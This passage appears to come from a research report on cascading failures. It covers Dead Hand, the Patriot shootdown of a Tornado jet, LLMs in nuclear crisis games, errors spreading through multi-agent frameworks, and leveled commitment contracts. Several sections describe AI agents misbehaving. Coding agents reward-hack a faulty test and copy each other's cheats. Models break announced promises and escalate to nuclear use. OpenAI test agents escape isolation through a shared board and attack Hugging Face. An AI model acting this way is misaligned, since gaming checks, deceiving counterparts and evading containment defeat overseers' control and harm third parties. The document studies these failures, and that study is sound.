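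Accounts differ on how automatic the Soviet system was. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, wrote that it could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead or cut off. He identified a test on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart and saw nothing remarkable in them. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe a semi-automatic system that would watch for a nuclear attack. If it couldn't reach the leadership, it would pass launch authority to a lower-ranking officer operating it, who could still refuse to launch.

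The Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it can't have influenced the other side, just as a secret bet by Schelling's house buyer can't influence the seller. It may have been more useful to the Soviet leaders. If they were sure somebody would retaliate even if they were killed, they had less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning.

RAND, an American research organisation, treats a false indication of attack from Dead Hand as one of three main ways a nuclear war could start by accident. The others are a false alarm from an early-warning system and a conventional war near Russia that escalates.

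Suppose a huge accidental explosion near Moscow looks like an attack and also cuts the lines to the leadership. The apparent attack and the loss of contact would seem to confirm each other, even though the explosion caused both. On Schwartz and Horowitz's account, the officer has the authority to launch only when he can't reach his superiors, so he would now have that authority and nobody to consult. If he launched, the United States would respond to a real attack.

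Earlier Soviet procedures left more time to discover a mistake. Podvig (2025) finds no sign that Soviet bombers ever patrolled with nuclear weapons on board, and describes how procedures changed in the second half of the 1960s, when missiles in silos could stay at higher readiness.

Dead Hand was meant for retaliation, but a country could also automate a threat to coerce others. A threat to start a nuclear war over a small country is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes it more believable. They asked members of the British parliament and public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. In one version people would decide whether to attack, and in the other a computer would launch the attack if it detected intervention.

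According to Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*, the study included over 100 MPs and more than 1,000 members of the public. With the automated threat, the public were over 13% more likely to think Russia would use nuclear weapons, and MPs were about 9% more likely to support backing down. Most people's answers didn't change, and among so few MPs, 9% is only a handful of people. Still, a government might want even a small advantage, or falsely claim to have such a system. If two rivals both built one, neither could back down, like the drivers who have both thrown out their steering wheels.

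### A minute to decide

Keeping a person in charge doesn't help much if that person has little time and no independent information. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how a Patriot missile battery shot down the British jet. The battery's computer classified the descending jet as a radar-homing missile. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The battery then sent an identification request and got no reply, most likely because the jet's transponder had lost power with no warning to the crew.

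The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and they launched the missile themselves. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had covered false alarms only briefly. Much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed.

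The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US investigators found no negligence and that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence, so the crew made the decision the rules were designed to produce. Under those rules, silence counted as evidence of an enemy, as loss of contact with the leadership did for Perimeter, although an aircraft with a broken transponder also fails to answer.

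The accident didn't lead to a cascade. The Tornado belonged to an ally, Britain, which responded with an inquiry. The same mistake involving a rival's aircraft during a crisis could have triggered retaliation.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have started to test how language models behave in such crises. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024), in which eight AI-run countries chose among 27 actions over a simulated 14 days. All five models tested tended to escalate suddenly, sometimes to nuclear weapons, even when the scenario began neutrally.

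In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led fictional nuclear powers in 21 two-player crises, including one game for each model against a copy of itself. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and at the same time chose what they would actually do. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

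At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games escalated to threats of a full-scale nuclear attack. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear moves, which included alerts and threats. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning or a limited set of strikes, and a simulated accident turned that choice into a full attack. Both times, GPT-5.2 had already escalated so far that a single accident could start all-out war.

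GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It usually showed restraint in its four games without a deadline and lost them all, but it won six of its eight games with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it held back for most of the game and then launched nuclear strikes on turn 19, shortly before time ran out. A developer who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it much safer than it was.

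Fear of a cascade can encourage escalation. In one game, Claude justified a nuclear threat by arguing that accepting its opponent's gains "would trigger cascade effects globally". In a scenario about keeping allies' trust, Claude and Gemini reached nuclear threats and finished within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

Payne also argues that credible threats can speed up a conflict. Two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible, and their game ended in seven turns. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and their game lasted 40 turns, so what each side promises seems to matter more than how credible it is. Each result comes from a single game.

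The simulation probably made escalation more likely than it would be in a real crisis. It had winners and losers, described some leaders as tolerant of risk, and in some scenarios presented the opportunity as one that might not come again. Deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of other details in those scenarios. No humans played the same games, although Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Each game had only two countries, so the results can't show how escalation would spread through a network of allies.

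A model's refusal to discuss nuclear strikes is weak evidence of how it would act in a game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. All nine models took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

### Rules on human control of nuclear weapons

No binding international treaty requires a human to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use them. China and the United States agreed to the same principle in November 2024. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026) describes that agreement as a valuable first step that leaves much to do.

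The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, adopted on 1 December 2025, demands that countries maintain human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons. The resolution isn't legally binding, and Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that every nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained. United Nations records of the earlier committee vote show 118 countries in favour, 9 against and 44 abstaining. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea all voted against.

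Some of these states accept the principle anyway. *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (News India Times, 2026) reports that India told the UN in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A month later, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war must never be fought. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the three leaders promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but made no arms-control commitments. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions.

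These promises are easy to make partly because "human control" can require so little. The Patriot crew had control of their missile, and the officer at Perimeter's controls would have had it too, if Schwartz and Horowitz are right about him. A rule that required only a human decision would allow both arrangements, even if the human had one minute to decide, a single screen for information and nobody to consult.

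## Spread of errors and cheating among language-model agents

Language-model agents that work in a team have to rely on text that other agents wrote for much of their information. Suppose a research agent notes that a shop keeps its sales figures in a certain file, but the shop has since moved them. A coding agent writes a program that reads the old file, and a reviewing agent checks the program against the note and approves it. The error came only from the research agent's note, which the other two agents treated as fact and built on.

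*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output states the claim or depends on it. For example, a coding agent that relies on a false note to write a program has adopted the note's claim even if the program never mentions it, because the error makes the program useless. An agent that repeats a claim only to reject it has not adopted it.

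### A model of how an error spreads

Xie and colleagues treat a team as a network, with a link from each agent to every agent that reads its output. They follow one false claim through the network from round to round. Two numbers describe how it spreads:

- *β*, the transmission rate, is the chance that an agent adopts the claim in one round because a particular neighbour has adopted it.
- *δ*, the recovery rate, is the chance that an agent that has adopted the claim drops it in one round.

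If *s*ᵢ is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim, its probability in the next round is

(1 − *δ*)*s*ᵢ + (1 − *s*ᵢ)(1 − Π(1 − *βs*ⱼ))

where the product covers every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads. The first part is the chance that the agent had already adopted the claim and keeps it. The second is the chance that it hadn't, but at least one neighbour now persuades it. With *β* at 0.4 and two neighbours that have both adopted the claim, that chance is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. Neighbours without the claim don't hold it back, as they would in Watts's threshold model.

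While few agents have adopted the claim, each round multiplies the number of adopters by about 1 − *δ* + *βρ*. *ρ* is the network's spectral radius, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of the table that records who reads whom. It measures how fast the number of routes through the network grows with route length. If five agents all read each other, every extra step offers four choices, so *ρ* is 4. If four workers exchange messages only with a hub, a step from the hub offers four choices and a step from a worker offers one, so the number of routes quadruples every two steps and *ρ* is 2.

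The claim tends to spread if *βρ* is greater than *δ*, and Xie and colleagues propose this condition as a warning sign. With *β* at 0.1 and *δ* at 0.3, the claim would spread among the five agents that all read each other, where *βρ* is 0.4, but die out in the team with a hub, where *βρ* is 0.2. An agent keeps a claim for 1/*δ* rounds on average, so *βρ*/*δ* is roughly the gain.

### Why the warning sign misses a chain

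In a one-way chain, each agent reads only the output of the agent before it. A line of five agents has no route longer than four steps, so its spectral radius *ρ* is 0. *βρ* is therefore 0 for any value of *β*, and the warning sign never appears.

An error can still travel the whole chain. If each agent has only one opportunity to pass it on and does so with 92% probability, the error reaches the fifth agent 72% of the time. The spectral radius describes growth over many rounds, but an error can move down a chain without growing, as the stoppage did from firm A to firm E.

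Xie and colleagues' own test shows the problem in a chain of five agents, with links only from each agent to the next. In each of 20 runs, they planted a random codeword and checked whether it appeared in each agent's output. The codeword reached an average of 92% of the agents, although *ρ* was 0. The formula for each round fitted these results well, so the error comes from the shortcut, not the underlying model. They describe the warning sign as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

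The codeword had no meaning, so this test measured how readily agents repeat text. Xie and colleagues needed a more realistic error to test whether agents would rely on a false claim.

### One error in six frameworks

In six frameworks, which are software packages for building teams of agents, researchers gave the first agent or the hub instructions containing an out-of-date notice about where a project keeps its data.

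| Framework | Who reads whom | Agents | Share that adopted the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LangChain** | One-way chain | 4 | 89% |
| **MetaGPT** | One-way chain; later agents read all earlier work | 4 | 100% |
| **LangGraph** | Workers and a hub | 4 | 100% |
| **CrewAI** | Workers and a hub | 4 | 100% |
| **AutoGen** | Everyone reads a shared conversation | 3 | 100% |
| **CAMEL** | Everyone reads a shared conversation | 3 | 100% |

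The error reached every agent in five of the six frameworks, even though the teams included reviewers. Both chains pass work only forward, so the warning sign would not have identified them either.

These results reveal little about how often errors arise on their own. The error was in the instructions, which an agent is supposed to obey, so the first agent was very likely to adopt it. The teams were also small. But in the experiment, once one agent relied on the notice, the others rarely questioned it.

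How far an error spreads depends heavily on where it starts. In LangGraph, an error planted in the hub infected 100% of the team, while one planted in a worker infected 9.7%. In CrewAI the figures were 100% and 15.9%. Workers in these frameworks communicate through the hub, so a worker's error goes no further unless the hub accepts it.

A late correction also has more work to undo. When Xie and colleagues intervened at step 2, the team had produced an average of 1.0 round of work containing the error, compared with 2.9 rounds at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. These figures don't show that late corrections fail, although agents may well find it harder to accept a correction that contradicts four rounds of consistent work. In separate tests, errors that an attacker planted also spread widely through most of the frameworks.

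### Tracing claims back to their source

Xie and colleagues built a layer of software that sits between the agents and checks their messages without changing who talks to whom. It works like this:

1. It splits each message into single claims and records where each claim came from.
2. It compares them with claims it has already confirmed. If a claim follows from those, it goes through. If it contradicts them, the layer returns the message to its sender with the evidence and asks for a rewrite.
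3. Many claims do neither. Depending on the mode, the layer passes them on with a warning label, checks only those from influential agents, or checks them all.
4. If the sender keeps repeating a contradicted claim, the layer removes the claim and sends the rest of the message.

The table compares the three modes with a simpler method in which each agent reviews its own message before sending it. Tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, largely determine the cost.

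| Method | Runs with no error in the final result | Tokens per usable, error-free result |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents review their own messages** | 32% | 12,700 |
| **Layer labels uncertain claims** | 89% | 21,200 |
| **Layer checks influential agents' uncertain claims** | 93% | 30,800 |
| **Layer checks every uncertain claim** | 94% | 57,600 |

In each mode, the layer kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs on average. The lowest rate was 58%, for the cheapest mode with LangGraph under one kind of attack.

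Finding errors did almost no good unless the layer could also block them. When Xie and colleagues switched off blocking, only 3% of runs ended without the error, compared with 2% when there was no layer. An existing tool that blocked whole messages kept errors out of 79% of final results, but only 11% of runs produced a result that was both error-free and usable. Removing a single claim instead of the whole message lets the rest of the work continue.

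The warning sign also predicts outcomes poorly here. In LangGraph, the cheapest mode cut *β* from 0.42 to 0.07 and the final share of infected agents from 80% to 18%. The warning sign still predicted growth because *δ* was close to zero, which kept *βρ* greater than *δ*. The infection did grow, but too slowly to spread far before the job ended.

The layer also needs a source to check claims against. In these tests, it used a knowledge base that the researchers had built for the purpose. A team doing original research or relying on private company data may not have such a source.

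### Chains that reduce errors

Passing work along a chain can also remove mistakes. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, asked chains of two or three language models about ten subjects, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each model saw the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 by the share of it that lacked factual support.

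In the three-model chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. From one answer to the next, the models corrected 35% of individual claims, weakened 19%, left 21% unchanged and made 7% worse. They dropped most of the rest, including some that were true. Accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

However, the main experiment always ran GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B last, so the last answer might have been better because it came last or because LLaMA wrote it. In a smaller test with other orders, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it went first and about 0.33 when it went last. Position therefore seems to account for roughly 0.09 of the original fall of 0.15, and the choice of model for the rest. GPT-5.3 was also about as accurate in last place as in first, so the small loss of accuracy in the main experiment may have come from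 LLaMA rather than from the chain.

Jamshidi and colleagues also set out a simple model. Each answer keeps a fraction *α* of the previous answer's errors and adds an amount *c* of new ones. If *α* is below 1, the errors settle at *c*/(1 − *α*). For example, if each answer keeps half of the previous errors and adds 0.1, the score settles at 0.2. Making the chain longer doesn't lower that level, because each language model adds new errors as it removes old ones.

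These results are consistent with Xie and colleagues'. Any of the three models could probably spot a mistake about photosynthesis from general knowledge, but general knowledge isn't enough to work out where a particular project keeps its data. Jamshidi and colleagues' models were also improving an answer, while agents in a working team often accept earlier work and move on to the next task. An error is most likely to spread when the agents that receive it can't check it and have no reason to try.

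### Cheating in teams

Agents can cheat by reward hacking, which means passing an automated check without doing the work properly. This cheating can spread even when each agent has clear instructions not to do it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, with 20,111 agents.

Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests for it was wrong, as if a calculator test expected 2 + 2 to equal 5, so a correct program would fail it. An honest agent could submit a correct program anyway or report the faulty test. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing a program that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

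In one experiment, agents worked in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. They could open a record of their teammates' submissions from the previous round, with labels showing whether the system had accepted each one. Of the agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

### Contagion or a common cause

The gap between 94% and 4% could come from contagion or from a common cause. Suppose a model always cheats on one problem and never cheats on another, and several teams work on each problem without anyone opening the record. Then 100% of agents with a cheating teammate would have cheated, compared with 0% of agents with honest teammates, even though no agent had influenced another.

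A shared model or shared instructions can produce this pattern, and shared instructions did so in Vaid's teams. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had nothing to copy. Only 7% of agents working alone had cheated.

Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone that received this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and didn't receive it. The first wave of cheating therefore had a common cause.

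Vaid tested for contagion by controlling what each agent saw. Some agents received a record containing a planted cheat and others received one without it, while the model, instructions and problems stayed the same. A common cause would affect both groups equally, so a difference between them has to come from the record. A single accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 44% to 96%.

That is strong evidence of contagion, but the gap is 52 percentage points instead of 90. Differences between the problems may explain some of the original gap, because teams in which nobody had cheated were more likely to have a problem on which the model rarely cheats. Seeing honest teammates may also have discouraged some agents from cheating.

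The other models that Vaid tested varied widely. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for a version of GPT-5.6 called Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could have copied a cheat. Sharing a model can therefore make contagion more likely, as well as produce failures that look like contagion. If one copy would follow a single bad example, the other copies probably would too, and the network has no stable nodes to stop a cascade.

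Vaid also changed only the label on the cheat. When a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw them in the record still cheated. Each honest program those agents could see had failed the test. Agents seem to treat acceptance as permission, but a rejected cheat still shows them a method.

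Warnings worked much better before the system accepted a cheat than afterwards. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had accepted. In teams with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Cheating could also carry over to a new problem. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, even though its record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so starting a new conversation removed most of the effect.

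### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating would spread from one agent. Each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted correct programs.

Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. All the agents used the same model, so if the model alone were responsible, cheating would have appeared anywhere in the network, not mainly beside agents that had already cheated. This evidence is a little weaker than that from planted records, because Vaid controlled only where the cheating started. Some agents also cheated before any neighbour had. Seeing honest neighbours fail the test may have prompted them. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest failures, and none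 did with an empty record.

On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but it reached only 12% when the planted honest agents posted warnings. On another problem, the planted agent cheated throughout, but none of the other 3,055 agents did. How far cheating spreads can therefore depend on the task.

Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbours were also each other's neighbours. The experiment was too small to rule out chance as the cause of this difference. Threshold models would predict the difference if a single cheating neighbour often leads an agent to cheat, because random links keep reaching agents that haven't yet seen any cheating.

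### When the original cheat has gone

A planted agent that cheats in every round keeps supplying a bad example. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested whether cheating can continue without its source. They trained small models in a way that led them to cheat, then gave those models' work to other models as examples.

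Given ten examples from one of these sources, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 85% of the time and GPT-5.5 less than 1%. Vaid found almost the reverse: a newer Claude model resisted the cheating, while several OpenAI models copied it. The two experiments used different kinds of cheating, so a model's result in one setting may not hold in another.

Next, Hu and colleagues removed the source and let each agent learn from the previous agent's work. Honest solutions gradually replaced cheating ones on the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks cheating persisted along several of the chains and increased in one set of chains.

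A simplified version of their analysis shows why difficulty matters. Suppose each agent sees *k* earlier programs that passed the check, and a small share *x* of these are cheats. About *kx* of the agents will see one, and a fraction *θ* of those will copy it. Honest agents pass the check with probability *u*. Among the programs that pass in the next round, the share of cheats is therefore about *kθx*/*u*, so

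gain = *kθ*/*u*

If agents see five programs and copy a cheat 10% of the time, the gain is 0.56 when honest agents pass 90% of the time, and the cheating dies out. If honest agents pass only 30% of the time, the gain is 1.67 and the cheating spreads. The gain rises, even though agents are no more willing to cheat, because fewer honest programs pass and cheats make up more of the programs the next agents see.

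### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

Outside an experiment, it is harder to tell whether behaviour spread from one agent to another or had a common cause. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but many of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the incident.

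More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours of its first message on 8 July. By 13 July about 1,200 had taken part, and about 700 of these had joined the attack. Some of this spread was clearly contagion, since an agent could not respond to messages on a board it had never found. One agent also recruited others by giving them tasks, and they often passed on parts of that work. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to that agent.

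But the agents also had reasons to act alike. Many had a task that was accidentally impossible, so they were already looking for another way to pass. OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, so part of the growth came from new arrivals rather than faster spread. Most of the agents probably also ran on the same model. Greenblatt (2026), in a separate summary with the same title, says the main model involved was an unreleased and highly persistent OpenAI model, and estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

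The figure of 700 out of 1,200 therefore does not measure how contagious the attack was. The agents that found the board were not a random sample of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. To measure contagion, investigators would need a comparison group of agents with the same model and the same impossible tasks but no access to the board.

Developers can stop contagion by cutting links between agents, but this doesn't fix a flaw the agents share. Using several different models helps with shared flaws, unless the models all depend on the same information. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, AI traders generally moved prices closer to their proper value, but this benefit disappeared when the traders shared an information source. When that source was misleading, the market could be less stable than one in which everyone traded at random.

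### Agents that can make promises

These studies are about beliefs and behavior, while Hammond and colleagues' claim is about commitments that agents can't easily abandon. An agent that had copied a cheat or joined the attack could have stopped, because nothing bound it to continue.

Several experiments have tested promises that agents are free to break. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models write a private plan, publicly announce what they would do, and then act. In the games with the most deception, when models broke their announcements, they had already planned to do so in more than 90% of cases. Some models treated announcements as binding while others treated them as cheap talk, and the resulting gap in payoffs lasted for all ten rounds. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) also found that leading models readily broke promises that carried no penalty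 when doing so increased their payoff. If one agent were set to act on another's announcement, a false announcement could trigger that action.

Other experiments do enforce agents' agreements. The contracts and mediators that Tewolde and colleagues tested were binding, and the programs in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* responded to each other's code. But these experiments tested whether agents would cooperate within a game, not whether one agreement could trigger another elsewhere in a network.

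*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) is the closest test of commitments in a cascade. In one of its simulations, 15 language-model agents have money in the same bank and can keep it there or withdraw it in each of 12 rounds. The bank can survive if enough agents keep their money in, but withdrawals force it to sell assets at a loss, which gives the remaining agents more reason to withdraw.

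Fu and colleagues ran this simulation five times with each of seven models. When depositors could not communicate or make commitments, the bank failed in 77% of the runs. The researchers then let depositors make promises to stay, which the simulation enforced. When depositors could form their own coalitions, the bank failed in 26% of the runs.

Early commitments mattered more than paid ones. Banks could also offer depositors money to stay, but averaged over all simulations, about 30% of agents joined early under paid offers, compared with about 60% under coalitions. In a second simulation, lenders decided one after another whether to demand repayment from a borrower. Without commitments, the borrower failed in 83% of runs. Unpaid agreements organised by the borrower worked better than coalitions.

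All the agents in a run used the same model, so some of the failures may have had a common cause. With four of the seven models, the bank failed in every run where the agents couldn't make commitments. Fu and colleagues also chose the banks' finances so that either outcome was possible, so 77% is not an estimate of how often a real bank would fail.

In these simulations, a depositor that has committed to stay can't join a run, so the commitment removes it from the chain. The pledges in the line of five firms had the opposite effect. Researchers could test that case in Fu and colleagues' simulation by letting depositors commit to withdrawing once a set number of others have done so, then checking whether the bank fails more often than it does without commitments.

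## Commitments with an exit

Depositors who had committed to withdraw once others did would need a way out if the first withdrawals turned out to be a mistake, and so would the firms in the line of five. The terms of a single commitment can decide how far a chain runs. If C could leave its pledge for a fee smaller than its gain from carrying on, it would pay the fee and keep working, and the chain would end at B.

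### A price for leaving

Sandholm and Lesser (1996), in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*, proposed contracts that either side can leave by paying the other a decommitment penalty fixed in advance. After that, neither the work nor the payment for it is owed. They called these leveled commitment contracts because the penalties set the level of commitment. If the penalties are zero, both sides are free to leave, and if they are large enough, the contract is fully binding.

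Suppose a supplier agrees to make a part for $10. It expects to spend $6, but there is a 30% chance that its cost will rise to $30 before work begins. The buyer values the part at $14.

| | Supplier, binding contract | Supplier, penalty of $5 | Buyer, penalty of $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost stays at $6 (70%)** | $4 | $4 | $4 |
| **Cost rises to $30 (30%)** | −$20 | −$5 | $5 |
| **Average** | −$3.20 | $1.30 | $4.30 |

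The supplier would refuse the binding contract because it would lose $3.20 on average. If the supplier can leave by paying a $5 penalty, it does so when its cost rises, and both sides gain from signing.

A higher price could also make the binding contract worthwhile for both sides. The supplier's average cost is $13.20, so a price of $13.60 would give each side only 40 cents. The exit is worth far more because it lets the supplier avoid spending $30 on a part worth $14.

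If the penalty were more than about $9.33, the supplier would refuse this contract too. If it were only $2, the supplier would leave as soon as another customer offered $13 for the same part.

The two sides could instead write a contract that lapses if the supplier's cost rises. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) explains why this is often impractical. The parties may not foresee every event that matters, and there are soon too many combinations of events to manage. The supplier may also be the only one who knows its own cost, so it could lie. If the supplier can leave by paying $5, it doesn't need to prove that its cost rose.

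### When the buyer has promised the part to someone else

Now suppose the part is worth $14 to the buyer because the buyer has agreed to resell it to a third firm at that price, and owes that firm $9 if it doesn't deliver. When the supplier leaves, the buyer receives $5 and owes $9, so it is $4 short. If it has $4 to spare, the chain ends there. Otherwise the third firm gets less than it is owed and may fall short on its own promises.

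The buyer still makes $1.60 on average from the two contracts, so it has good reason to sign both. But with the exit, what passes down the chain is a financial loss instead of a missing part. A firm with reserves can absorb that loss, whereas extra cash did not help the firms whose pledges required them to stop.

The buyer could avoid the shortfall by raising the supplier's penalty to $9. The supplier would then make 10 cents on average, so it might still sign. If another link in the chain raised the penalty to $12, the supplier would lose 80 cents on average and refuse. The buyer could also cut what it owes the third firm to $5, but the third firm would then bear more of the risk.

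Another approach is to set the penalty after the fact. In US auctions of radio frequencies, the Federal Communications Commission let bidders retract a winning bid, then auctioned the licence again. If it sold for less, the first bidder paid the difference. A bidder who retracted a $50 million bid would owe $8 million if the licence then sold for $42 million. This fully protects the seller, but Sandholm and Lesser point out that bidders have to decide whether to retract without knowing what it will cost them.

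An and Lesser (2011), in *Negotiation Over Decommitment Penalty*, compared ways of setting penalties in simulated markets with many agents. Letting each pair negotiate its own penalty gave the agents a higher total payoff than a fixed penalty or one set as a percentage of the price. However, an agent that made a new contract had to leave its old one, so the agents couldn't form chains of contracts that depended on one another. A buyer and supplier negotiating a penalty have little reason to consider a third firm.

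### Waiting for the other side to leave

In Sandholm and Lesser's main example, a client wants a task done and a worker could do it. The client may later find someone else to do it for between 0 and 100, and the worker may later get another offer of between 0 and 110, with every amount equally likely. The client therefore expects to pay 50 elsewhere and the worker expects to earn 55, so no price for a binding contract suits both.

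The client and the worker can still agree on a price of 52.5 if the client can leave by paying 30 and the worker by paying 20. The client's average cost falls to about 45.8, and the worker's average earnings rise to about 61.7.

The worker has to decide first whether to leave. An offer above 72.5 would cover both the price and the penalty, but a worker who thinks ahead leaves only for an offer above 87. Suppose the offer is 80:

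- If the worker leaves, it earns 80 and pays 20, which leaves 60.
- If it stays, there is a 22.5% chance that the client will leave, because the client does so if it finds someone for less than 22.5. The worker then takes the offer of 80 and also collects 30, for a total of 110. Otherwise it earns 52.5. The average is about 65.4.

So the worker stays. In general, it leaves only for an offer above

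*r* + (*w* + *pc*)/(1 − *p*)

where *r* is the price, *w* and *c* are the worker's and client's penalties, and *p* is the chance that the client will leave. The more likely the client is to leave, the longer the worker holds out.

More than three quarters of the time, the client stays too, and the worker has to do a job for 52.5 when it could have had 60. If the two sides have to decide without knowing each other's choice, each has a reason to stay in the hope that the other will pay to leave. A contract can then remain in force even though each side would have done better to pay and leave. Delay can also hurt agents further down a chain, who have less time to find a replacement.

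Without a trusted third party, each side wants to announce its decision last. Sandholm and Lesser suggest that both sides send encrypted decisions and release the keys only after both messages have arrived.

Despite this waiting, they proved that some leveled contract gives both sides more than a given binding one whenever there is a chance that one side's outside offer will be good enough. The proof assumes that both sides know the odds, and an agent that misjudges them may sign a contract that loses it money. It also covers only the gains of the two sides, not the effects on others who depend on the contract being kept.

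### Withdrawals that go round in circles

One withdrawal can give another party reason to withdraw. When a worker leaves for a better client, that client may drop the worker it had already hired, who then displaces someone else. Sandholm and Lesser warn that such a chain can return to its starting point and repeat.

Suppose three firms, X, Y and Z, can each work with only one partner at a time. X prefers Y, Y prefers Z, and Z prefers X. A firm earns $5 with its preferred partner, $2 with the other one and nothing alone, and leaving a partner costs it $1. If X and Y start together, Y leaves X for Z. Then Z leaves Y for X, and X leaves Z for Y. X and Y are together again, no work has been done, and firms that look only one step ahead will repeat the cycle.

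A penalty that rises over time can break the loop. If one firm switches each day and the penalty for every contract rises by $1 a day, leaving will cost $3 on the third day, which is all a firm gains by switching, so the switching stops. But if the penalty restarts at $1 with each new contract, it never gets high enough, because no contract lasts more than a day.

Anderson and Sandholm (1998), in *Leveled commitment contracting among myopic individually rational agents*, reached the same conclusion from simulations. Penalties that rose with a global clock shared by all contracts prevented endless loops, while local clocks couldn't guarantee this. Leveled contracts also gave significantly better results than binding ones, though the kind of leveled contract made little difference.

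A drawback of a global clock is that it may prompt many agents to leave at once. If everyone knows that the penalty for leaving will rise tomorrow, every agent with doubts has a reason to leave today.

*Leveled commitment contracts with myopic and strategic agents* (2000) compared penalties in longer sequences of contracts. Some agents looked ahead and others didn't, and some were selfish while others cooperated to increase total welfare. Low but nonzero penalties worked best in every setting. Among agents that didn't look ahead, selfish ones even reached a higher total than cooperative ones when penalties were low, and they reached it faster. These comparisons were about total welfare, so the best penalty for containing a cascade could be higher.

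### When to reconsider and whom to tell

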